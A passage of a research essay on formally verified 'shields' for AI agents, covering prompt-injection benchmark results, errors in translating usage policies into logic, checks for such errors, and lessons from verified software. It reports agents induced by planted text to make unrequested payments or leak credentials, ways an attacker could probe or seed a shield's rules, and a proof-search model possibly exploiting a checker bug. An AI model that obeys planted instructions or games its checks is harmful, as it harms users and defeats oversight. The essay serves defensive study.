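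The payments happened in 8 of the 288 banking trials, and in 11 of 140 trials with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B. In one of the Llama trials, the customer had only asked a question, and the agent sent $40,000 in four instalments. Yu and colleagues say the policy permits these payments because one clause allows transfers to anyone in the transaction history. But another clause forbids changes that the account holder did not ask for, and their formal policy applies that clause to payments. The formal version is a weak translation because it counts every payment to a known payee as requested. A better condition could stop the payments without changing the written policy.

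Even a perfect translation would have let through the email with the passport number. The written policy allows personal details to go to an address that the user has named, and the user had asked the agent to write to that address.

Formal policies drawn from sources other than a company's handbook can also be incomplete. Progent has a language model write rules for each task from the user's request. When Yu and colleagues ran it on the same banking tasks, attacks still succeeded in 16 of 288 trials (5.6%). Twelve of these successes were in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The request did not give the recipient's account number, so the rules could not restrict the recipient and allowed payments to the attacker's account. NOMOS blocked the attacker in both tasks, but in one it also blocked the genuine payment because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

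### One shield with different formal policies

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a shield that enforces rules written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. FORGE records which messages and tool results could have influenced each proposed action, so a rule can forbid sending an email that depends on both a secret file and an untrusted document. Its guarantee, like LEANGUARD's, covers only compliance with the formal policy, which a language model can translate from English.

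Palumbo and colleagues ran two formal policies through the same shield on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. The first blocks consequential actions once the agent has untrusted text in its context. The second checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and where the action's target came from. In the runs below, the system also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

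| Formal policy | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Block after untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Check the request and the target | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The enforcement guarantee is the same for both policies, and both nearly eliminate successful attacks, but the agent completes almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the second. That 29-point difference comes from the content of the rules, which the guarantee does not cover. Neither policy is a mistranslation of the other, but the comparison suggests how much can depend on the choice of rules when enforcement is fixed.

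FORGE's customer-service trial used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which are stronger models than those in the other two trials. Palumbo and colleagues translated τ²-bench's airline and shop policies into Datalog and ran every task four times per model, with and without the shield. They measured success by the benchmark's own criteria, which do not depend on the Datalog rules. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, although Gemini's airline score fell slightly.

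The improvement was concentrated where the shield intervened. In the airline tasks, it blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model, and success in those 33 was 31.1 points higher than without the shield. In the shop, it intervened in 72 of 342 combinations, and success in those was 8.3 points higher. Agents usually do worse when a shield blocks legitimate steps, so these results suggest that the Datalog rules were not often too restrictive.

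These results provide much less evidence about under-restrictive errors. In the other 117 airline combinations, the shield blocked nothing. The agent may have followed the usage policy, or it may have broken a clause that the Datalog rules missed, and a success score often does not show which happened. In the NOMOS trial, 52 of the 239 shop conversations that succeeded without a shield contained at least one violation of the reference rules.

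### An opponent who looks for the gap

In all three trials, the shield left the agent fewer ways to act harmfully. An agent without a shield can break any clause of the usage policy at any time. Behind a shield, the failures came from clauses without a rule, conditions that were too weak, wrong information about what the customer had approved, and harmful text in the agent's replies. These faults are much easier to list and fix than a language model's general unreliability.

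Sankar and colleagues obtained an extreme version of this result on DTap, a second benchmark of planted and direct attacks. Attacks still succeeded in 289 trials behind LEANGUARD, but the shield had not allowed a call that changed data in any of them. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a false statement of company policy or a manipulated diagnosis. However, the formal policy in that experiment gave the agent no permission to change data, and the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

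A small remaining gap is reassuring only if agents rarely propose actions that fall into it. The τ²-bench trials measure how often this happens with simulated customers who make ordinary requests and know nothing about the formal policy. If the airline installs U and none of the benchmark's tasks involves an insured customer who has already flown, the trial will show no improper refunds. But a real customer who discovers the error can exploit it on every trip and tell others about it. Because the shield is deterministic, it will allow the refund every time the agent proposes it on the same facts.

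Refusals may help someone find such an error. All three shields can return the reason for a refusal to the agent, and NOMOS includes the text of the clause. This helps an honest agent correct its call. In one airline conversation, the agent told the customer that an automated policy gate had blocked the booking. An attacker who gets such explanations could work out from them which conditions the formal policy checks and which it leaves out.

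Yu and colleagues also tried an attack written with knowledge of their rules. The planted text claimed that the account holder had approved the payment and that the payee was already known. None of the 144 trials sent money to the attacker's account, because the shield takes its facts from database records and the user's own messages. Payments to known payees went through in 7 of 144 trials, compared with 8 of 288 under the standard attack, but these counts are too small to show a real increase. They describe the test as internal and not a substitute for an independent team of attackers.

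Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could get into the victim's transaction history by sending a small unsolicited payment. The shield would then treat the attacker as a known payee and allow transfers to that account. The written policy has the same weakness, so correcting the translation would not help. AgentDojo's attacks can edit the text of existing records but cannot create new ones, so its 0% result does not cover this attack.

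## How well translation errors can be caught before deployment

The airline wants to catch mistranslation U before it affects an insured customer. A solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true) could compare U with a correct formula and find a customer whom the two treat differently, but an airline that had a correct formula would install it instead of U. Any check before deployment therefore has to compare the formal policy with something else, such as an English description of it, a second translation of the same text, or a property that the policy ought to have.

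### Back-translation

In back-translation, a language model or a fixed template turns the formal policy back into English, and a second reader compares the result with the usage policy. U would come back roughly as "refund if the booking is under 24 hours old, or the airline cancelled, or the customer is insured". The reader should notice that the condition about flown legs is missing. O would come back as "refund if the customer has flown no leg and is insured", which lacks two of the three grounds for a refund. So the method can in principle reveal errors in both directions.

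*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses two models to check whether a formula matches its requirement. The first model describes the formula in English without seeing the requirement, because a model that has seen the requirement tends to read it into the formula. The second sees only the two English texts and decides whether they mean the same thing. In one test case, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the formula described removing the last one. A verifier would accept a program that removes the last element, because it satisfies the formula. The first model reported that the result keeps everything except the last element, and the second spotted the contradiction.

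The benchmark used to test claimcheck has 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal version, in four formal languages. The two versions disagree in 1,380 pairs. In 1,029 of the 1,854 matching pairs, the researchers rewrote the formula without changing its meaning, so that a model cannot score well just by detecting edits. claimcheck caught 94.5% of the mismatches in Dafny, a language for program contracts, and 88.4% in Lean. It also raised false alarms on about 8% of the matching pairs in Dafny, 13% in Lean, and 22% in the worst of the four languages.

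Amster and colleagues also tried showing one model both the requirement and the formula, with the same hints on what to look for. In every language, claimcheck did better overall, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. In Lean, the single model caught 95.9% of the mismatches, more than claimcheck did, but it also wrongly flagged about 30% of the matching pairs. An airline more concerned about missed errors than unnecessary reviews might prefer the single model.

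Keeping the first model ignorant of the requirement helps catch errors. When it could see the requirement, the catch rate fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. But the extra step matters less as the judging model improves. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge, the single model with hints scored within a point of a claimcheck variant that also shows the judge the formula. This was true in all four languages.

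The catch rates probably overstate how well the method works. In two of the languages, most of the wrong formulas (92% and 83%) are negations of the correct one, which are the easiest errors to spot. The Lean set also contains subtler errors, such as a changed number or "more than" in place of "at least", and it had the lowest catch rate.

### Inserted errors and real ones

Access-control rules are closer to a shield's rules than mathematical theorems are. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) translates 714 sentences from requirements documents for a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. A language model fills in a form for each sentence, recording who may, must or must not do what, and under which condition. Ordinary code then writes each rule as an English sentence from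 a fixed template. A separate call to a model, the judge, compares that sentence with the source sentence and the two sentences preceding the source, and checks whether the source states the rule. Five simple checks that don't use a model look for other signs of translation errors, such as a source sentence containing "may" or "must" that produced no permission or duty. A person reviews whatever the judge or these checks flag.

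To measure the judge's catch rate, the researchers put errors into rules that a previous system had extracted.

| What the researchers changed in the rule | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Turned a permission into a prohibition, or the reverse | 120 of 120 |
| Named a different response to an event | 50 of 50 |
| Named an unrelated resource | 118 of 120 |
| Named a different actor | 114 of 120 |
| Named a broader resource than the text does | 109 of 120 |
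| Named a different action | 104 of 120 |

Overall, the judge caught 94.6% of the 650 errors. It also flagged 4.5% of the 691 unaltered rules, though some of those flagged may really have been wrong. Tests of whether the policy is well formed caught only 11 of the 120 rules that covered too broad a resource.

The catch rate was lower on errors that the translating model had made itself. The researchers themselves marked 31 of the 714 sentences as wrongly translated. The judge and the simple checks together sent 75 sentences, about a tenth of the document, to review, including 26 of the 31 (84%). Another 24 of the 75 had minor problems, and 25 were entirely correct.

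The five errors that escaped the checks matter more than their number suggests, because they include three of the four that dropped a condition, and the error in U is a condition dropped from a permission. Of the other 27 errors, 18 recorded a stated permission or duty as a mere fact about what belongs to what, and the checks caught 17 of these. When the lost statement is a permission, this type of error makes the system withhold access it should give. None of the six types of inserted error was a dropped condition, so the 94.6% figure is almost no evidence of how often the method would catch U. Four dropped conditions is a tiny sample, but there is a plausible reason the checks missed three of them. The judge decides whether the source sentence states the rule, and a rule that has lost its condition still matches the rest of the sentence word for word.

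A later step can also undo a correct translation. The enforcement software in this study cannot evaluate conditions, so the standard export kept them only as comments. For 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%), this gave more access than the text allows. The judge checks the rules before export, when the conditions are still there, so it cannot detect the loss. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that withholds conditional permissions and leaves them to the application. More generally, a back-translation should start from the rules that the shield will enforce.

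### A misreading that sounds right

Some errors disappear when the formula goes back into English. Suppose a translator applies "has flown no leg" only to the 24-hour condition:

(not Flown and Within24h) or AirlineCancelled or Insured

This formula allows a refund in 13 of the 16 combinations of facts instead of 7. A natural English description of it is "refund if the customer has flown no leg and the booking is under 24 hours old, or the airline cancelled, or the customer is insured". This description is almost word for word the usage policy and is ambiguous in the same way, so a judge comparing the two would approve.

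Translating the sentence several times and comparing the results is a better way to find this type of error. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, with settings that encourage variation. A solver then compared the five formulas pair by pair. For 12 requirements, at least two formulas differed in meaning. For example, one requirement covers flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another covers "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed in how they treated a rate of exactly 200.

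The solver reports each disagreement as a concrete case, which for the refund rule might be an insured customer who has already flown out. A model then rewrites the requirement until all five translations agree, and the user reviews the new wording. This produced agreement on all 12 requirements. But the model chooses which reading to write down, so agreement shows that the new text is clear, and the user still has to confirm that it says what the manufacturer meant.

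### When independent translations agree on an error

Agreement among translations does not guarantee that they are correct. One could have a model translate a rule 30 times, use a solver to group the formulas that mean the same, and take the largest group, but *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this vote can fail.

They call a formula sound if everything it allows is intended, and complete if it allows everything intended. A correct formula is both. U is complete but unsound, because it allows all proper refunds and some improper ones. O is sound but incomplete, and M is neither. In a shield, an unsound formula has an under-restrictive error and an incomplete one has an over-restrictive error.

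In one example, a program must return the last position in a list where the value is lower than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Out of 30 translations by the model Qwen3.6-Flash, the largest group won with 8 formulas, while the correct formula came up only 5 times. All 8 allowed the program to return −1 even when such a position existed, so the winning translation was complete but unsound, like U.

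Voting works well when errors are independent and scattered, because the wrong formulas then differ from one another while the right ones match. Samples from one model are not independent. They share the same training and prompt, and the same reading of the sentence is most likely each time, so a mistaken reading tends to recur. In the requirements study by Newcomb and Ochoa, four of six models misread the rule about the manual override in all five attempts. If each attempt had failed independently at the study's average rate of one in four, five failures in a row would happen about one time in a thousand. Extra samples from the same model therefore add much less evidence than independent samples would. Dai and colleagues note that earlier research found shared errors between different models too.

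Their remedy is to make the model express the rule in two unlike ways. It takes four steps:

1. The model produces ten ordinary translations of the text.
2. An algorithm cuts these formulas into fragments and builds two small formal languages from the pieces. Both languages can express all ten formulas, but never with the same structure.
3. The model translates the text ten more times in each language.
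4. The system accepts a formula only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

The model has to work out the meaning in two different ways, so it should repeat the same mistake less often. Dai and colleagues tested this on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. They counted an accepted formula as correct if it rejected no correct output and exposed every faulty program in the tests, even if the solver left up to a fifth of the correct outputs undecided. The table shows the share of accepted formulas that were correct.

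| Model | HumanEval+, voting | HumanEval+, two languages | LiveCodeBench, voting | LiveCodeBench, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42% | 52% | 28% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash without extended reasoning | 63% | 68% | 44% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash with extended reasoning | 70% | 81% | 61% | 69% |

The two-language method is especially good at removing formulas that allow too much. Its accepted formulas that passed the tests on correct outputs rejected 96.2% of the faulty LiveCodeBench programs, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative. Even so, between a fifth and a half of the accepted formulas were wrong.

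However, the method often accepts no formula. It accepted one for about 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting did so for 73% and 49%. But the initial translations contained a correct formula for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, so voting must have approved many wrong ones. For a shield, returning a rule to a person is safer than accepting a wrong rule that won a majority vote.

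Using two languages reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. When two ordinary translations of a HumanEval+ task were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time. This rate fell only to 22% when one translation came from each language. On LiveCodeBench, it fell from 10% to 6%. Most of the remaining false acceptances came from tasks where all ten initial translations were wrong. The second language helps little on these tasks because the algorithm builds both languages from the same wrong formulas.

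### Proving an invariant

An invariant proof tests the formal policy against a property it should always have. In Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, the policy's author writes down the starting conditions and a bad state, such as one where secret data has entered the agent's working memory. A language model then tries to prove that no permitted sequence of actions, however long, leads to the bad state. If it can't, it looks for a sequence that does lead there. Lean checks the proof or the counterexample, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such invariants for a policy of 24 rules with many exemptions.

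U violates the invariant that nobody gets a refund after flying a leg. The search would quickly find a counterexample in which a customer booked this morning, has flown the first leg, and now asks for a refund. Lean would confirm that U permits the refund. This is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion because it gives the airline a specific case to examine. A proof of the invariant would rule out every such case.

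But the result depends on what the author chose to forbid. Suppose the airline worries that agents will give refunds out of kindness, and states only that nobody gets a refund without one of the three grounds. U satisfies that invariant, so the proof will succeed. The method therefore catches every error that violates a stated invariant and no others, and no benchmark can measure how many errors an airline's own list will cover.

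Invariants of this type catch only under-restrictive errors, so O would pass. To expose O, the airline would need a statement of what must be allowed, such as that an uninsured customer who has not flown can always get a refund if the airline has cancelled the flight.

The invariant also has to be correct, but it is usually shorter than the policy, and its author can work from the harm it should prevent instead of the policy's wording. For example, someone in the fraud department who has never read the formal policy could well think of customers who fly and then make a claim.

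### Signs that do not compare meanings

Developers often fall back on checks that a solver can run without human input, such as whether the rules contradict each other. Hall and Eiers tested how well this consistency check catches errors by writing a plausible fault into each of their 64 dialysis requirements, one at a time, and translating the faulty version. In one case, the original requires disconnection and an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and the faulty version requires the opposite. All 64 faulty sets were consistent, so the check caught none of the faults.

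Comparing each faulty formula with the formula for the original requirement caught 63 of the 64, but this comparison needs a trusted original. The high catch rate shows that the translation responds to changes in the text, which rules out a model that ignores details, but the translation of the original text could still be wrong.

They also ran a round trip that differs from claimcheck's. A model turned the formulas into English and back into formulas, and the solver found that all 64 new formulas matched the old ones. U would also pass this test. Its English description leaves out flown legs, so a faithful translation of that description gives U again, and the solver finds the two equivalent. The original text was used only in a separate score for similar wording, which averaged 96%. So the round trip mainly measures whether a model can describe a formula and rebuild it.

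Hall and Eiers call these measures useful but incomplete proxies, and say their approach does not directly measure faithfulness to the original intent. That seems right, because a contradiction or a failed round trip is a good reason to reread a rule, but a pass is weak evidence that the rule is correct.

### Whether checking only relocates the trust

One could object that every method here replaces trust in the translation with trust in something else. Back-translation relies on a judge, voting on the samples, and an invariant on its author. If the airline checks the judge, it has to trust that check, and so on without end.

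A fallible check can still lower the risk by catching some of the translator's errors, so the objection would be decisive only if the airline wanted certainty. How much the check lowers the risk depends on whether it and the translator fail on the same rules.

Suppose a translator gets 100 of 1,000 rules wrong. A check catches 90% of the errors, and somebody corrects the ones it catches. If all errors are equally easy to catch, 10 wrong rules remain, and a second check that is just as good and fails independently leaves one. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 errors are misreadings so natural that every checker shares them. The first check still catches 90% of the other 80, but it misses the remaining 8 and all 20 shared misreadings, so 28 wrong rules remain.

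| | Wrong rules after translation | After one check | After two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equally easy to catch | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 errors escape every check | 100 | 28 | about 21 |

The second check has hardly helped. If errors in a policy's 45 rules are independent, the chance that all the rules are right after one check is about 64% in the first case and 28% in the second. A developer who had measured the 90% on easy inserted errors would not notice the difference.

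The access-control study suggests that real errors behave more like the second case. The first judge was the same model as the translator, and it missed 5 of the 31 real errors. Habib and colleagues repeated the check with a judge from another model family, which missed 7. Four errors escaped both judges, so the second caught only one that the first had missed. If the misses were unrelated, about one error would have escaped both. Part of the overlap arises because both runs used the same simple checks, which had already caught the errors that leave the judge nothing to read. But even among the 13 or so errors left to the judges, we would expect fewer than three shared misses by chance.

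A second check is worth more when it draws on different evidence from the first. Replaying old conversations, as Yu and colleagues did for NOMOS, tests the rules against what customers and agents actually did, so it can expose an over-restrictive rule whose English description sounds fine. Translating the rules back into English can expose an under-restrictive rule, which a replay cannot.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that translates English statements about what a piece of Java code should do into formulas, and combines three sources of evidence to check them. A model first proposes five formulas. Monty then describes each formula in English and compares the description with the original statement clause by clause in both directions, so omitting a clause counts against the formula. It also runs the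 code to see which formulas hold in practice. If the best formula that holds and the best one that fails both look faithful, Monty finds a concrete case where they differ and asks the user what should happen.

With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, the share of returned formulas that were correct rose from 75.0% for the model's first attempt to 91.6% on the main set of 416 statements. On 39 statements written by a person, it rose from 64.1% to 85.2%. A program that had the correct answers stood in for the user in these experiments, so the figures assume a user who never makes a mistake. The improvement was also much smaller, from 16.7% to 22.7%, on 66 statements that were deliberately false of the code. For most of those, none of the five proposed formulas was right, so the tool had no correct formula to select.

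Asking the user also ends the regress. A translation is correct if it matches what the airline meant, and only the airline can settle that. Its staff may be unable to read the formula, but they can say whether an insured customer who has already flown out should get a refund. For the refund rule, they could go through all 16 combinations of facts in a few minutes and find every error in U, O or M. A rule with 20 facts has more than a million combinations, so someone must choose which to ask about. If every translation contains the same mistake, comparing them will never bring up the case that would expose it.

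## What the record of formally verified systems shows

Some wrong rules will get past every check, so some shields will go into use with a proof about a faulty formal policy. Shields for AI agents are too new to have a long record of failures, but engineers have been proving other software correct for decades, and researchers have searched that software for faults. If a proof moves the risk from the program to its specification and assumptions, the faults should turn up there, and if it also gives a real guarantee relative to that specification and those assumptions, the proved parts should have few faults.

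### Three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent when messages go missing or a server crashes. The developers had machine-checked proofs that the servers follow a protocol for this. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and ran the systems with duplicated network packets and failing disk operations. They spent more than eight months looking for faults, including a specific search for faults in the protocols.

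They found 16 bugs.

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and threw an error when it got part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program was correct |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a duplicated request twice |
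| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Many of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the system ran in. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers sent updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make an old update overwrite a newer one. The proof didn't cover the network Chapar actually used, just as the water tank's shield assumed a narrower pipe than the real one.

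The specification bugs did no damage in the running systems. IronFleet's server discarded duplicated requests, although its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch that function off, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because as they understand the property they set out to prove, it doesn't include handling each request exactly once. So experts can disagree about whether a specification is wrong. IronFleet was safe because its programmers had built in more than the specification required. A shield has no such extra protection, because it evaluates the formal policy itself, so if the refund rule leaves out flown legs, no other part of the shield will check them.

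Fonseca and colleagues attribute the clean record of the protocols partly to redundancy. A verified part can fail only if the programmers make a mistake and a fault in the specification or verifier hides it. A shield with an under-restrictive error has less of this protection, because a customer who knows of mistranslation U can deliberately steer the agent to it, whereas a programmer's mistake falls in a specification gap only by chance. A shield has no such protection against an over-restrictive error, because one wrong rule is enough to block a legitimate refund.

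The zero in the table also depends on where one draws the boundary between the proved code and the layer underneath. One of the 11 shim bugs crashed Verdi when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function that a tool had generated from proved code ran out of stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues reasonably count the bug against the layer underneath, since the proof didn't cover memory use, but from a user's perspective the proved code crashed.

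For comparison, they sampled 555 bugs that users and developers had reported over a year in four unverified systems. Twelve of these bugs were in the protocols. They did not compare the total number of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger, have far more users, and had their bugs found in a different way.

The proportions still allow a rough comparison. In the systems without proofs, the components that correspond most closely to the shim layer (communication, recovery and logging) had 46 bugs, or about four for every protocol bug. At that ratio, we would expect about three protocol bugs alongside the 11 shim bugs. If bugs occurred independently, the chance of finding none by luck would be between 5% and 10%. This is fairly good evidence that the proofs helped, but the sample is small.

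### A compiler under random testing

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers, and compares the output of the compiled versions. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

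One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that produced incorrect code in its front end, which the proof did not cover. For example, when one version compiled a test of whether −1 is at most a value that is either 0 or 1, the compiled code returned false.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, a separate tool that runs after CompCert, rejected numbers that were too big, as the developers had assumed it would.

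All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stage, where a compiler rearranges code to make it faster. In CompCert, where proofs cover this stage, Yang and colleagues found none after about six years of processor time. This is stronger evidence for the value of proof than the distributed systems provide, because the same tool tested every compiler. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proofs to cover some of the front-end steps that had contained bugs.

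A proof can also remove an assumption that another proof depends on. Yang and colleagues point out that a faulty C compiler can undermine the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers had proved properties of its C source code. At the time, that proof relied on the compiler being correct, and random testing kept finding bugs in C compilers. A verified compiler can replace part of that assumption with a theorem.

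The translation from prose to a formal policy is harder to cover with a proof. CompCert's formal definition of C has the same weakness, since the official C standard is written in English. But Yang and colleagues could compare CompCert with other compilers that separate teams had built from that standard, and they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. An airline usually has no independent implementations of its refund policy to compare, and when language models translate the policy several times, the translations often share mistakes.

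### WPA2 and a theorem that stayed true

WPA2 is the security protocol on most Wi-Fi networks. A laptop and a router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh key, then encrypt their traffic with that key. Each encrypted message uses a nonce, a number that must never repeat with the same key.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) reports that researchers published proof sketches for the WPA2 handshake in 2005. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) lists two proofs that had made WPA2 look safe, one that the key stays secret and one that the encryption protocol is secure.

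Vanhoef and his colleague Frank Piessens then broke WPA2 without guessing the password. An attacker positioned between the two devices blocks the laptop's last message, which confirms that it has installed the key. When that confirmation doesn't arrive, the router resends its previous message. The laptop then installs the same key a second time, which resets the nonce to zero. It starts reusing old nonces, and the attacker can decrypt messages.

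The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about its secrecy remains true while the attacker reads the traffic. The fault lay in the connection between two sound results. This type of encryption is safe only if nonces never repeat, and the result about the handshake didn't cover what happens when a device installs a key twice. A shield can have the same gap between components, as LEANGUARD did in its trial when the simulated confirmation step misreported what the customer had approved.

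The first repairs were also flawed. Vanhoef and Piessens argued informally that their proposed fix would work, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found new attacks that bypassed both fixes.

Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attack. Formal models of protocols usually assume perfect encryption, so the researchers had to loosen that assumption to let the attacker exploit repeated nonces. The model reproduced the known attacks when the fixes were left out. After adding certain later fixes, the researchers used an automated prover to show that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates the two devices.

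Reproducing a known attack is a good test of a model, and an airline could adapt it by collecting improper refunds its staff have paid and checking that the formal policy blocks every one. U would fail if any of them went to a customer who had already flown and who met one of the three grounds for a refund.

### A compression program proved correct in Lean

Experts spent years on most of the systems above, but AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a compression program in Lean. In March, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), announced in *Lean* that lean-zip's code was "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

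In April, the blog post kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break it. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing wouldn't know that the program had proofs and give up early. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory faults in the program's own code. It did find two faults elsewhere:

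- **The archive parser**, which reads the headers of ZIP files, had no proofs. It believed whatever file size the header stated, and a tiny file claiming to be enormous made it run out of memory and crash.
- **The Lean runtime**, which supports every running Lean program, miscalculated how much memory to reserve when a program asked for an extremely large amount. It reserved about 23 bytes, and the program could then write past the end of them.

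One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem's "every possible input" therefore means every input to the compressor. The file that crashed the parser was 156 bytes long and hadn't come from the compressor, so the theorem didn't apply to it. The theorem would also hold for a program that just copied its input, but lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format and passed the test suite of the program it replaced.

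The 105 million runs are good evidence about crashes and memory faults, which this type of testing is meant to find, but much weaker evidence that the output is always right.

Both LEANGUARD and Tether rely on Lean, so faults in Lean matter to shields. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how Lean accepted a very short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both versions could derive a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

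The small core that checks proofs, called the kernel, wasn't at fault here. The proof had used an option that also relies on Lean's compiler being correct, and Lean shows this when a user checks which assumptions a proof depends on. But Lean's release notes describe fixes for several soundness bugs in the kernel itself, which could make it accept an invalid proof. Some require a malicious program running alongside the kernel, while others can also get past a separate checking procedure unless the user adds an independent proof checker.

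Someone who writes a proof about refunds in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a fault in the checker. The risk is greater when a language model searches for the proof, as in Tether, because the model may exploit the fault instead of finding a valid argument. In either case, the airline can fairly easily run the finished proof through a second checker.

### A permission list with one wrong entry

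*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a failure that involved no formal proof. A deployed coding agent asked for a person's approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown servers, but its developers had mistakenly left one such command on the list of those it could run without approval. Instructions hidden in a file led the agent to read secret credentials and leak them through that command.

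On this account, the software followed an incorrect list, so a proof that the agent always obeyed the list would not have stopped the leak. The error was under-restrictive and occurred in a much simpler rule than the airline's.

Unlike Tether's list of trusted components, the paper's trusted computing base (everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold) includes the policy. The paper also traces the leak to two broader failures: the agent had access to more commands than it needed, and nothing controlled where the secrets could go. A separate control on the flow of secret data might have stopped the leak even with the wrong entry in the list.

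### How far the record applies to shields

The record supports both expectations. Researchers found faults in specifications, interfaces and tools, but few in the proved parts, even when they searched hard. The value of a proof depends on how often the proved part would have failed without it. Protocols for distributed data and the optimising stages of compilers are hard to get right, so proofs there prevent many bugs. A program that checks a refund request against a list of permissions and prohibitions is much simpler, and ordinary testing would probably find most of its faults.

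Verification also works best when the specification is much shorter than the program, because people can then read the specification and check that it is right. The central theorem about lean-zip, for example, can be stated in one sentence. For a shield, most of the complexity is in the policy, which the proof assumes is correct. LEANGUARD's enforcement theorem is short too, but it refers to a formal policy of 45 rules, and somebody has to check all of them.

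Flaws in specifications are likely to cause a larger share of failures in shields than in the record of formally verified systems. Only 2 of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in specifications, while 42 of the 43 remaining violations in the NOMOS trial came from missing or incomplete rules. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the NOMOS trial tested specifically for breaches of the written policy. The 2 in 16 is also probably an undercount, because a bug in a shim layer tends to crash something, whereas a gap in a specification has no symptoms as long as the program does more than the specification requires.

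The cases are also not a representative sample, because researchers write about verified systems that failed in an interesting way and seldom about ones that ran for years without incident. The counts don't give failure rates either, because nobody recorded how long the three distributed systems had run or how many requests they had handled. Of the cases here, the compiler study comes closest to a controlled comparison.

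Specialists wrote the specifications for nearly all of these systems, often over years, and other specialists read them. Usage policies translated by a model get less attention, and leaving specifications to models is becoming more common. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that writes both specifications and proofs with almost no human work. The workflow produced over 1,200 theorems for three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Machine-written specifications can therefore be useful, because a failed proof may expose a fault in the code. But the number of theorems doesn't show how many of the specifications match what the developers wanted.

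Even if the proved parts have a good record, proof may not be the best use of a developer's time. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, part of a mailing-list discussion of the distributed-systems study, Jones (2017) argued that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other methods using the same resources. Instead of spending a week proving that the shield obeys its rules, the airline could have its refund staff spend a week going through the rules case by case. If the shield's software is simple and a model produced the rules, the staff review would probably prevent more bad refunds.

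## Whether blocking too much costs less than allowing too much

Staff who review a formal policy case by case will find clauses they can't settle, and someone then has to decide whether to block or allow the actions in question. A natural rule is to block when in doubt, since the airline can later pay a refund it refused but may never recover one it paid. Whether this rule is right depends on how many actions each error affects, what each action costs, and how long the error lasts.

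### The break-even ratio

The expected cost of a wrong formal policy has two terms:

expected cost = (wrongly allowed actions × cost of each) + (wrongly refused actions × cost of each)

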